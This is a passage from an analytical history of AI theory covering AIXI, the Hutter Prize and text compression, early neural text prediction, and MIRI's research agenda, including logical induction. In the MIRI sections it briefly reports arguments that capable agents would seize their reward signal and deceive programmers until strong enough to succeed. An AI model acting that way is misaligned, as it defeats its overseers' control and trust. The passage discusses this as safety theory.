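The opposing view seems right about any planning that the data reflect, but AIXI's planning is different. In the table above, B is the better action. If 70 out of 100 experts would nevertheless choose A, an accurate predictor of experts gives A a probability of 0.7, and a program that samples from it will usually print A. AIXI would always print B. A perfect predictor of experts reproduces their errors, and surpassing the experts requires something else, such as reinforcement learning. Still, a machine that planned as well as experts in every field would be extremely powerful. The predictor is only one component of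 AIXI's formula, but that was a poor reason to expect little from predictors.

### Scaling AIXI down

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter proposed AIXI as the gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. He had already designed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to *l* bits and *t* computation steps per turn.

The obvious design would have kept AIXI's formula and left out any environment program that exceeded the limits. Hutter rejected it because the exhaustive planning would still be hopeless. In chess, a program that tries every line of play within a reasonable time plays very badly. AIXItl instead searches through complete agents:

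1. It checks every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps the agent programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own future reward, as measured by the universal prior.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

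Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes AIXItl, a version that takes a "best vote" among programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimates are at least as high as those of any agent within these limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per turn, plus the time to check the proofs. Even a limit of 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs. Hutter thought that AIXI could be implemented directly for toy problems at best. He suggested that other methods might help to make it practical, and mentioned neural networks mainly as a way to process its inputs and outputs.

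Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. They kept AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner, but replaced each with a method that needs less computation. Their predictor used context tree weighting, a data compression technique that mixes many simple rules for predicting the next bit from the most recent bits, and gives the simpler ones more weight. Their planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the predictor and takes more samples for actions that look promising.

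They tested the program on small games without giving it the rules. In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls around it. In the tiger game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and meeting the tiger loses 100. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two matching reports gains about 6.7, so a good player has to give up points to listen before opening a door. The program also played Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against an opponent using an optimal strategy, and noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random.

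Veness and colleagues list what the program needed to play at or near the best possible level:

| Game | Turns of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the player could see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and could smell food a few squares away. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when it could eat them.

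Veness and colleagues also swapped their planner for a much cruder one, which tried each possible first action and then simulated random moves. The average reward hardly changed on most of the games. In the tiger game, for example, it fell from 1.12 per turn to 1.11. The large exception was a harder tiger game, in which the player had to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. The average there fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Veness and colleagues thought that in their modest set of games, careful planning mattered less than an accurate model of the environment. This is some evidence that an agent's performance can depend mostly on its predictor, although games this small cannot show how widely that holds.

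The predictor also limited the program. Veness and colleagues were optimistic that richer predictors and more computing power would help, but thought it unrealistic to expect their current version to handle real images or sound. In these tests, the predictor used at most the previous 96 bits, which covered less than four turns of Pac-Man and would hold 12 characters of ordinary text.

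## The Hutter Prize and the researchers who treated compression as a route to AI

The predictor that Veness and colleagues put inside their agent came from data compression, a field in which programmers had competed for years to shrink files of ordinary text. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, thought this competition was about AI. He argued that a program could compress English as well as possible only if it knew what people know. Hutter later paid for a contest based on the same idea. The people around the contest can be compared with MIRI because they shared its theory of ideal prediction, and some of them applied it to text.

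### Mahoney's compression test

Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) proposed a replacement for the Turing test. He considered the Turing test expensive and subjective, and thought it rewarded machines for copying human weaknesses. At the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test contest, some of the human participants told the judges that they were computers, and one always replied to the judge's second-to-last message. Some programs steered every conversation towards a prepared story. Mahoney wanted a score that anyone could check, so the examiner would connect the machine's sequence predictor to an encoder, compress English text, and calculate the bits per character.

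Mahoney based the pass mark on experiments that tested how well people predict text. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had volunteers guess a text one character at a time. From their guesses he estimated that English written with only 26 letters and the space carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next character instead, and estimated no more than 1.3 bits. A program that treated all 27 symbols as equally likely would need 4.75 bits. Mahoney set the pass mark at 1.3, and the best compressor he knew of needed 1.87.

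Mahoney's example of the knowledge involved is the unfinished phrase "roses are r". A vowel usually follows an r at the start of a word. Grammar makes an adjective likely, the meaning of "roses" suggests a colour, and anyone who knows about roses will guess "red". A predictor without this knowledge spreads its probability over more continuations, so it needs more bits to encode the text. Mahoney also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases. The swaps were reversible and left the file the same size, but they broke patterns that a compressor could use. He found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning.

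He explained the link with conversation more simply in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). Write P(s) for the probability that people would produce the text s. A machine that could compute P for every text could respond to a question q with the answer a with probability

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The machine would then give each answer as often as a person would, and a judge could not tell the two apart. Real people do not all write alike, but Mahoney pointed out that this helps the machine, because a judge who expects variety will excuse small differences. A machine could even pass with an inexact model by always giving the likeliest answer, since it has no need to copy people's occasional mistakes. Perfect compression requires the exact probabilities, so he considered it the stricter test.

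This is close to how a chatbot built on a language model answers questions, and Mahoney described it 14 years before GPT-3.

Mahoney also considered the objection that people understand text well but cannot compress it. He replied that compression involves two tasks. The first is recognising that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod", which people do easily. The second is turning probabilities into codes, which is simple for a computer but hopeless for a person, whose estimates change from moment to moment. He accepted that some knowledge comes from the senses, and that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face by reading. But he could not think of a question in words that tests such knowledge and that a reader could not learn to answer. For example, a blind person can know that the sky is blue because someone has told them.

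The argument applies to a perfect predictor. It gives no reason to think that a program halfway to perfect prediction would be half as capable, and it doesn't show how to build a perfect one. Mahoney called it an "open question" whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He preferred this approach to writing the knowledge in by hand, which the Cyc project had been attempting for 22 years. But when he asked whether his benchmark would lead to AI, he answered that nobody knew.

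### The file and the rules

Jim Bowery, who had proposed a compression prize in 2005, suggested Wikipedia as the text to compress. Hutter put up the money and opened the contest in 2006. It aims to encourage intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Contestants first had to compress enwik8, a 100-million-byte file. In 2020 Hutter replaced it with enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, and raised the nominal prize from €50,000 to €500,000. About three quarters of enwik9 is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting code.

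An entry must reproduce the file exactly. Anyone who beats the record by a certain percentage receives that percentage of the nominal prize, with a minimum award of €5,000 for a 1 per cent improvement. The program must run on a single processor core with less than 10 GB of memory and without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip researchers usually use to train neural networks. Hutter gives a time limit of 100 hours in the Prize's FAQ, though the table of records lists 50.

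The score includes the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file. Without this rule, a contestant could submit an empty file together with a one-gigabyte program that prints enwik9. Since 2020 the score has also included the size of the compressor, because Hutter wanted to discourage contestants from working out the compressed file by hand or on a supercomputer and submitting a program that just outputs it.

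Hutter limited computing power to reward ideas rather than spending. The first winner had no suitable computer and cycled eight kilometres to a friend's to test his code. Hutter also argues that GPUs discourage inventive methods because they favour algorithms that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. His example is sparse neural networks, in which most connections are missing. He thinks that they may be better than dense ones, but that they could not easily benefit from GPUs until the chips supported them.

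### The record and the methods behind it

As of April 2026, the latest award listed on the Prize's page was the eighth, which went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll for a program they submitted in September 2024. Their total of 110,793,128 bytes is about a ninth of the original size, or 0.89 bits per character. The program improved on Orav's previous record by 1.59 per cent and earned €7,950. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on their work.

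Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix* uses context mixing, in which many small predictors each estimate the next bit from a different aspect of the preceding text, such as the last few letters or the last few words. Another part of the program combines their estimates and learns as it goes how much weight to give each. Beforehand, the program reorders the Wikipedia articles to make them easier to compress, replaces words with short codes from a dictionary, and rewrites the formatting. Hutter describes the leading compressors as "messy combinations of many ideas".

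In his talk *The Hutter Prize*, Alex Fraser (2026) said that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning grammar, meaning or just formatting. He suspects that recent entries fit this one file too closely. The prize pays the same for a one per cent reduction in size whether it comes from a better model of English or a neater way to store web links.

The record is also well below Mahoney's pass mark of 1.3 bits per character, although nobody would call these programs intelligent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mahoney's applies to text reduced to 27 symbols, while enwik9 contains capitals and punctuation, which are harder to predict, and formatting code, which is easier. In 2006 he noted that nobody had measured how well people predict this file. Hutter estimates that if people need only 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower figure, they could in effect compress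 it to 75 MB, which is much smaller than any winning entry.

### Why the contest did not lead to language models

After an earlier award, Bowery (2024) remarked in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* that the winners had "predicted the next token" since 2006, many years before it was fashionable. This is broadly fair, although the winning programs predict bits rather than whole tokens. The contest therefore set a task very similar to pretraining more than a decade before GPT-3, but it contributed little to GPT-3's success.

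In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen blames the scoring rule. He praises counting model size toward the score as an elegant defence against memorisation, but argues that it now excludes the large models through which AI has improved. Suppose that one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model scores better only on more than about 800 TB of text. The Prize's file, enwik9, is 800,000 times smaller than that. On enwik9, 0.01 bits per byte saves only 1.25 MB in total, so a model that grows by more than 1.25 MB to achieve that saving scores worse.

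*cmix-obias* works within these limits. It includes a neural network that was trained in advance to correct the other predictors and whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes. A language model developer would add billions of weights for a similar gain, because the usual measure of a language model's quality ignores its size.

Contestants can keep a network's weights from counting towards the score by submitting it untrained and having it learn while it compresses, so that only the code counts. Hutter recommends this and acknowledges that very large transformers have produced the best results this way. But they are too slow for the Prize's limits on time and hardware, and the size rule excludes large networks trained beforehand.

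Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file and still counts the decompressor, but without the prize's limits on computing. It accepts slow programs and GPUs, and pays no prize money. In 2021 the French programmer Fabrice Bellard entered the second version of nncp, a compressor built around a transformer that updates its weights as it processes the file. With 56 million weights and a single GPU, it beat cmix, the best of the context-mixing programs, by more than 3 per cent. A later version led the table in March 2026 with 107,261,318 bytes. It needed about 67 hours to compress the file and almost as long to restore it.

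Another transformer has since overtaken it. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes, which put the program in second place when he submitted it in September. He first trained a small two-layer transformer in advance and compressed its 34 million weights into 4.33 MB, or about one bit each. When compression begins, the program copies the two layers to make a network of twelve layers and 163 million weights, which keeps learning as it processes the text. Because the 4.33 MB counts toward the total, the advance training helps only if it saves more than that.

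Branwen takes Bellard's success as a sign that the benchmark moved towards modern AI as soon as the constraints loosened. Branwen is right about the methods, but the gains have been modest. The file from He's transformer is less than 5 per cent smaller than the Prize record. So the computing limits explain why transformers did not win the Prize, but lifting those limits did not turn a compressor of enwik9 into anything like GPT-3.

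The shortage of text probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 300 times the number of characters in enwik9. Mahoney had wanted to keep the data small. In 2006 he argued for relaxing the limits on memory and processor time as hardware improved, but wrote that "only the training/test data should be limited". He feared that with a collection the size of Google's, a program could judge a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without learning any grammar. He also considered one gigabyte a natural amount because a person processes roughly that much language in a lifetime. The developers of language models used far more text than any person could read, and their networks still learned to handle sentences that nobody had written.

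Hutter defends the limits by arguing that a good idea should show its worth in 100 hours as well as in 10,000. He says he would be thrilled to see an algorithm from the contest excel at an AI task when given a thousand times the resources. He also suspects that some large networks only appear to beat the Prize's records, because their training data may have included the texts used to test them. This is a real problem with published scores, but a contest that tests methods only on a small scale cannot show which of them improve most on a large one, and that difference turned out to be decisive for language models.

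The Prize also had little influence partly because it paid little. Its eight awards total less than €40,000, so it mostly attracted individuals working in their own time. Branwen would keep the premise but change the test. Contestants would submit frozen programs to predict future Wikipedia edits, which nobody could memorise. They would also see the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them.

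### What people who shared the theory expected

Several researchers who accepted the link between prediction, compression and intelligence had to decide what to build. Their statements from before 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, are the best evidence of what the theory led them to expect. Later statements can explain why language models worked, but the researchers already knew the outcome when they made them.

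Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped lead the Swiss institute where Hutter developed AIXI, had tried neural text compression long before the Prize. In *Sequential Neural Text Compression* (1996), he and Stefan Heil trained a network to predict the next character in newspaper articles and used its predictions to encode the text. Their program compressed better than the widely used Lempel-Ziv methods but was about a thousand times slower. Bellard's compressor uses the same basic method with a newer type of network.

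Schmidhuber nevertheless thought general intelligence meant building agents. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed rewarding an agent whenever it gets better at compressing its own observations, so that it seeks out patterns it can learn but has not learned yet. *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes one network that learns to predict the world and a second that chooses actions and learns to use the first. This resembles AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner, with networks in place of the uncomputable parts.

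Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), at the same institute under Hutter. Two years later he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who treated the thesis as a sign that work on general AI could begin. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that his estimate for when human-level AI would arrive had a mean of 2028, which was early for the time. DeepMind first became known for agents. In 2013 its researchers presented a network that used reinforcement learning to learn Atari games from the screen and the score. Games suited the reward-based measure of intelligence that Legg had developed with Hutter. The two had also written that a superb compressor of dialogue could pass the Turing test, but Legg did not make building one the company's plan.

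Hutter paid for a contest in text prediction, while most of his own research concerned agents. When he enlarged the Prize in 2020, he acknowledged that training on billions of words had made language processing "tremendously successful" in recent years. Yet he expected contest results to improve by at most about 1 per cent a year for the next 20 years, with a small chance of a breakthrough. By 2023 he was a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone*, and that year he co-authored *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

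The theory and the later technology match most closely in the work of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large network to predict the next character of Wikipedia articles and other text. They justified the project mainly by its practical uses, such as better file compression, but they also speculated, citing Hutter's contest, that compressing text to the theoretical limit would require an understanding equivalent to intelligence. Sutskever, who went on to build language models, had thus given the Prize at least some thought, which slightly weakens Branwen's claim that it had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

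Sutskever continued in this direction at OpenAI, where in 2017 he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had given the network no labels for this. The result was early evidence for Mahoney's view that a program has to learn about meaning to predict text well.

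Sutskever gave a fuller theoretical defence only in 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley titled *An Observation on Generalization*. If a good compressor can store two collections of data together in less space than it needs to store them separately, the saving measures what they have in common, and therefore how much the first can help with predicting the second. Unlabelled text can help with a later task for the same reason. He presented the Kolmogorov compressor, which finds the shortest program for any data, as the ideal, and training a large network as a practical approximation to it. The talk came after GPT-4, so the 2011 remark is better evidence of what he expected beforehand.

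Before 2018, people who knew the theory well mostly concluded that they should build agents. Mahoney saw that a perfect text predictor could hold a human conversation, but he did not forecast that training on raw text would produce one. Sutskever was training large neural text predictors, and even he and his co-authors offered the connection with intelligence as speculation. He also had practical experience of what neural networks could learn as they grew, which Solomonoff's theory does not provide. MIRI's failure to name language models was therefore normal among people who started from the same mathematics.

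Neither of MIRI's two agendas discusses the Hutter Prize, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not seem to have published any substantial assessment of it. They may have expected little from text compressors, or seen better compression as work on AI's abilities, which fell outside their agenda.

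## What MIRI used the ideal theory for

Hutter and Legg used the theory of ideal prediction as a standard for building agents, but MIRI's researchers used it mainly to find gaps in what anyone understood. They asked how a person would solve a problem using a computer with unlimited power, and if they had no answer, they treated the problem as a subject for research. They called this method unbounded analysis, and it is the best-documented reason language was not on their agenda.

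### Poe, Shannon and programs too large to run

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda, explained the method in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay MIRI published in July 2015. He and his colleagues looked for problems they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". They might suppose, for instance, that computing power was abundant and that the machine had a very simple goal. Soares argued that if a problem still baffled them under those assumptions, they were missing some basic idea, which would be useful whatever kind of AI people eventually built.

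His main historical example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside, but one of his arguments was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could work because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, the position does not determine either player's next move.

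Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a machine could deal with this. It can go through every legal move and every reply, to the end of every possible game, and then work backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. Shannon put the number of variations at about 10^120, so no real machine could finish the search. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, after several further inventions, but Shannon, unlike Poe, already knew what work a chess program had to do.

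*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky 2021, written in December 2015) uses the same story to explain why a program for an impossible computer is worth having. Someone with Shannon's understanding was about 50 years from a champion chess program, while someone with Poe's was about 150 years away. Yudkowsky compared Solomonoff to Shannon and considered Solomonoff's theory great progress, even though a practical method might still need a conceptual revolution.

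Soares wanted this kind of understanding because he did not trust testing alone. He described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit did not use the capacitors a human designer would have relied on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would never have revealed that possibility. Soares expected a search process smarter than people to find far stranger solutions, so he wanted its designers to know beforehand why it would produce only acceptable ones.

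He wrote that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability. They would only have lacked the tools to say what their systems could not learn, or to prove limits on those systems' errors.

### The box that asks about a conversation

To show what it means to solve a problem in principle, Soares imagined an indestructible box. The box produces a conversation and some questions about it, waits for answers in ordinary language, scores them for accuracy, and starts again. With enough computing power, a program could learn to answer very well in this way:

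1. It lists every possible program up to some limit of complexity and treats each as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. After each round, it discards the hypotheses that conflict with what the box has done.
3. For each answer it could give, it runs the remaining hypotheses to see what score they predict, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
4. It gives the answer with the highest predicted score.

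Suppose the box presents a conversation in which Anna lends Ben her umbrella, followed by the question of who has the umbrella now. The hypothesis "the correct answer is always the name mentioned last" predicts a high score for "Ben". It will fail as soon as the box presents a conversation in which Ben borrows the umbrella from Anna. After many rounds, the remaining hypotheses are those that match the box's scores on every kind of question so far. If the scores depend on grammar and on knowledge of umbrellas, these hypotheses have to reproduce the effects of both, even though nobody has supplied any linguistics.

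The method is a limited version of AIXI, and Soares noted that it would work equally well for a box that asked about pictures. The box has to be indestructible because the program evaluates every course of action. If the program could break the box open and set the score to the maximum, that plan would score higher than honest answers.

Soares then divided the open problems of AI into those that people knew how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even in principle. He put computer vision, natural language processing and every problem in which an agent has to maximise a reward signal in the first group. MIRI worked on the second group. In a note, MIRI's essay calls deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force, but that had been wildly intractable until a few years earlier. Soares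 considered such problems important for making AI more capable but less urgent for making it safe.

MIRI's agenda left language out because Soares's method selected problems that would remain with unlimited computing power, and answering questions about a conversation was not one of them. He recognized that it was "nowhere near" solved in practice. Soares and Fallenstein had reasoned similarly in 2014, when they suggested that people might ask an intelligent machine to find better and better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because the ideal was already clear. They thought it much riskier to delegate a task that people could not yet define.

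A researcher working for MIRI described the same order of work in an online discussion. One could first design a safe AI around Solomonoff induction, and then ask how far practical algorithms such as deep learning could replace it as the predictor. In this plan, a neural network that predicts well would be substituted into a design that does not yet exist.

The explanation accounts for MIRI's choice of research problems, but it is little evidence of what MIRI's researchers expected to happen. Soares's division doesn't depend on how soon a problem will be solved. It groups chess, which machines had mastered in 1997, with conversation, which they had not yet mastered. Someone could accept the division whether they expected deep learning to master conversation in five years or fifty.

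The box also needs someone or something to score every answer, which pretraining a language model on text does not require, and the program inside the box tries to get high scores. Soares treated language as a reward problem, in keeping with AIXI, so his example did not draw attention to the huge supply of text that a plain predictor could learn from without scores.

One passage in the essay could have encouraged a forecast. To show the value of solutions in principle, Soares noted that Legg's thesis had encouraged DeepMind's founders. If a solution in principle is a sign that practical work can begin, then practical work on conversation could begin too. But Shannon's solution in principle for chess came 47 years before Deep Blue's victory, so having such a solution is almost no help in predicting when practical success will come.

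Soares mentioned one research programme built on prediction. He wrote in a note that, instead of imagining unlimited computing power, one could ask whether building an aligned AI reduces to reliably predicting human behaviour. He attributed this approach to others and did not pursue it in the essay. MIRI had only three researchers at the time, so it could take up only a few of the questions its method produced.

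### Finding diamonds in an opaque program

As an example of a problem that nobody could solve in principle, Soares chose one whose goal involves no moral difficulty. The problem is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine may make it by any method and destroy anything in the process.

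Roughly, the program must build a model of the world, predict what would happen under each possible plan, and choose the plan whose outcome contains the most diamond. A Solomonoff-style search can find a model that predicts the machine's sensor readings. But that model is an arbitrary computer program, and no part of it is labeled "carbon atom". Running it would show what the cameras would record next year, but not how much diamond would exist. The box avoids this problem because its output includes the score.

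Having a person press a reward button whenever the machine appears to be making diamond does not fix this problem, because the machine's goal is then to get the button pressed, which it can do without making diamond. Soares and Fallenstein made this criticism of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They expected the highest-scoring agents to find clever ways to seize control of their reward signal. If the programmers punished such attempts, the agent would have reason to deceive them until it was strong enough to succeed.

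The agenda uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of locating the things one cares about inside a world-model. The task becomes harder when the model changes. A machine may start with a physics of solid atoms and later replace it with quantum mechanics, in which nothing corresponds exactly to the old atoms, but it should still know what counts as diamond. Soares observed that people somehow cope with such changes. They still recognise rocks after learning that rocks consist of atoms and that atoms consist of smaller particles. He and his colleagues did not know how to write a program that did this, even for the computer the size of Jupiter. They suspected that such a program would be easier to scale down to real computers than Solomonoff induction.

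None of this makes a predictor less accurate. A program that cannot locate diamonds in its own model may still predict its camera images perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that agents built to optimise their observations might well become superintelligent. They doubted only that anyone could align such agents with human interests. The problems MIRI saw in ideal prediction were therefore reasons to think that predictors would be hard to use safely inside an agent, but not that they would remain weak.

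### A learner inside its own world

Solomonoff's predictor receives a stream of data from a world it is not part of. A real computer is a physical object, and the world it studies can warm it, alter its memory or switch it off. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky discusses an agent that considers dropping an anvil on its own head. The agent should predict that doing so would end its observations, but a theory that places the learner outside the world has no obvious way to represent this.

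MIRI called the problem of learning about an environment from inside it "naturalized induction". Soares and Fallenstein began with three questions that any formal theory of learning has to answer, and compared what happens when the learner is outside its environment with what happens when it is part of it.

| Question | Solomonoff's answer | The difficulty for a learner inside the world |
|---|---|---|
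| Which worlds are possible? | Every computable one | Only worlds that contain the learner are possible, and nobody has defined which programs these are |
| Which worlds are more likely? | Those with shorter programs | Nobody knows the right measure of simplicity for worlds that contain the learner |
| What counts as success? | Accurate prediction of the next bit | The learner's actions and its own survival matter as well |

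A further problem is that a computer is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot hold a complete description of that world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of these problems, starts from the fact that such agents "must rely on models that fit within the modeled environment". They must also reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts that can change. *Embedded World-Models* points out that standard Bayesian learning works by elimination, so the learner has to begin with a list of hypotheses that includes the truth or something close to it. A learner much smaller than its world may be unable to write down such a list.

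A limited learner also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. The 2014 agenda illustrates this with a box that contains a contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can describe someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box. But someone else may have the full plans and still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path would take too long. That person is uncertain about a logical fact, which the standard theory can't represent because it assumes that anyone who knows the plans also knows all their consequences.

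*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how badly the assumption fails. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability that it is a 7 down to zero. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit will put that probability at about 10 per cent, which the theory forbids.

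### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* contains MIRI's main answer to this problem. It describes a computable method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI present it as a stock market:

1. A slow process proves theorems one after another and publishes them.
2. On each day, the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent.
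3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is any computer program that works out its orders reasonably fast. In technical terms, it runs in polynomial time, so the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
4. A trader exploits the market if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

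The rule in the last step is called the logical induction criterion. For example, suppose a program prints either 0 or 1 for each number it receives, and the reasoner prices both "it prints 0 for input 7" and "it prints 1 for input 7" at 80 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.60. At most one statement is true, so the trader will owe at most $1 and gain at least 60 cents. If the reasoner made the same mistake for inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader's profit would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or less, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the program.

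The other example concerns the digits of π. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 30 cents for claims that some far-off digit is a 7. A trader that sells a share in each of 1,000 such claims collects $300. If about a tenth of the claims are true, it pays out about $100 and keeps $200. By limiting how much it stakes at any one time, it can repeat this indefinitely at small risk. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no fast program can predict the digits. If one could, its trades would push the prices towards the truth.

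Garrabrant and his colleagues prove by construction that a computable reasoner can satisfy the criterion, even though there are infinitely many traders. Their algorithm adds traders over time, gives each a limited budget, and combines all their orders into those of a single large trader. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If a share's price is so low that the combined trader would buy it, the algorithm can raise the price until the demand disappears.

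The resulting reasoner predicts patterns in mathematics before they are proved. It also learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without the paradoxes that usually arise when a system reasons about itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that it can also learn from ordinary observations, given enough time to think. In the limit of infinite time, it predicts any sequence as well as Solomonoff's universal prior does, apart from a bounded total loss.

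MIRI could not simply use Solomonoff induction for this task. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) gives the example of ordinary arithmetic, which rests on infinitely many axioms. Given a list of statements marked true or false, Solomonoff's predictor assigns probability zero to all the axioms being true together, so it cannot reason from them.

Soares also described how MIRI arrived at logical induction. One earlier paper had shown how to respect known logical relations, such as two claims excluding each other, and another had shown how to learn from frequencies, such as how often a digit occurs. The simple methods for these two tasks seemed incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. In the setting used for the work on frequencies, someone runs all possible programs side by side and announces each result as it arrives, for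 example that program 37 has stopped with the output 1. The learner has to predict later results from earlier ones, much as Solomonoff's predictor does with bits.

MIRI's most important technical result of these years was therefore a theory of prediction, though it concerned the outcomes of computations rather than text. The researchers wanted to know what ideal prediction is for a reasoner with limited time, and they left building good predictors to others. Garrabrant and his colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

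### Whether an impossible program helps to find a possible one

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm raised a good objection to the comparison between Solomonoff and Shannon, pointing out that a complete search of chess is enormous but finite. Shannon also described a smaller search that looks a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning, which a machine of his time could have run to some extent. This was enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff induction, however, needs infinite computation, and a sceptic can reply that no possible technology will provide it.

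According to gjm, limiting the length and running time of the programs does not solve this, because any version large enough to be useful would still require too much computation for a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe. Several stages separate infinite computation from a practical program, and each may require an advance as great as Solomonoff's. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue concedes part of this, saying that the method "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is".

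Another commenter, John_Maxwell, doubted that practical solutions usually resemble those that assume unlimited computing power. A hypercomputer could sort a list by trying every possible order until it found the right one. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. An ordinary sorting method works quite differently and needs fewer than 100 comparisons. A third reader answered that even trying every order is a great step forward for someone who has no idea how to sort a list.

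That answer is fair, and it defends the main claim Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make. But in chess the ideal did more than define the task clearly. Shannon's tree also roughly described the machine that eventually won, since Deep Blue still searched through moves and replies. Sorting by trial doesn't resemble practical sorting in this way. If Solomonoff induction is more like the sorting example, it can define perfect prediction without showing researchers what the first successful predictor would look like.

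*When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, took the argument further in November 2018. Theories such as AIXI and logical induction describe a rule that considers a vast collection of strategies and favours the ones that do best. A real machine can run only one practical strategy. Similarly, a strong chess player does not even approximately follow the rule of consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past results, though the player may choose similar moves. nostalgebraist concluded that such theories become irrelevant or useless once theorists take seriously that an agent is part of its world.

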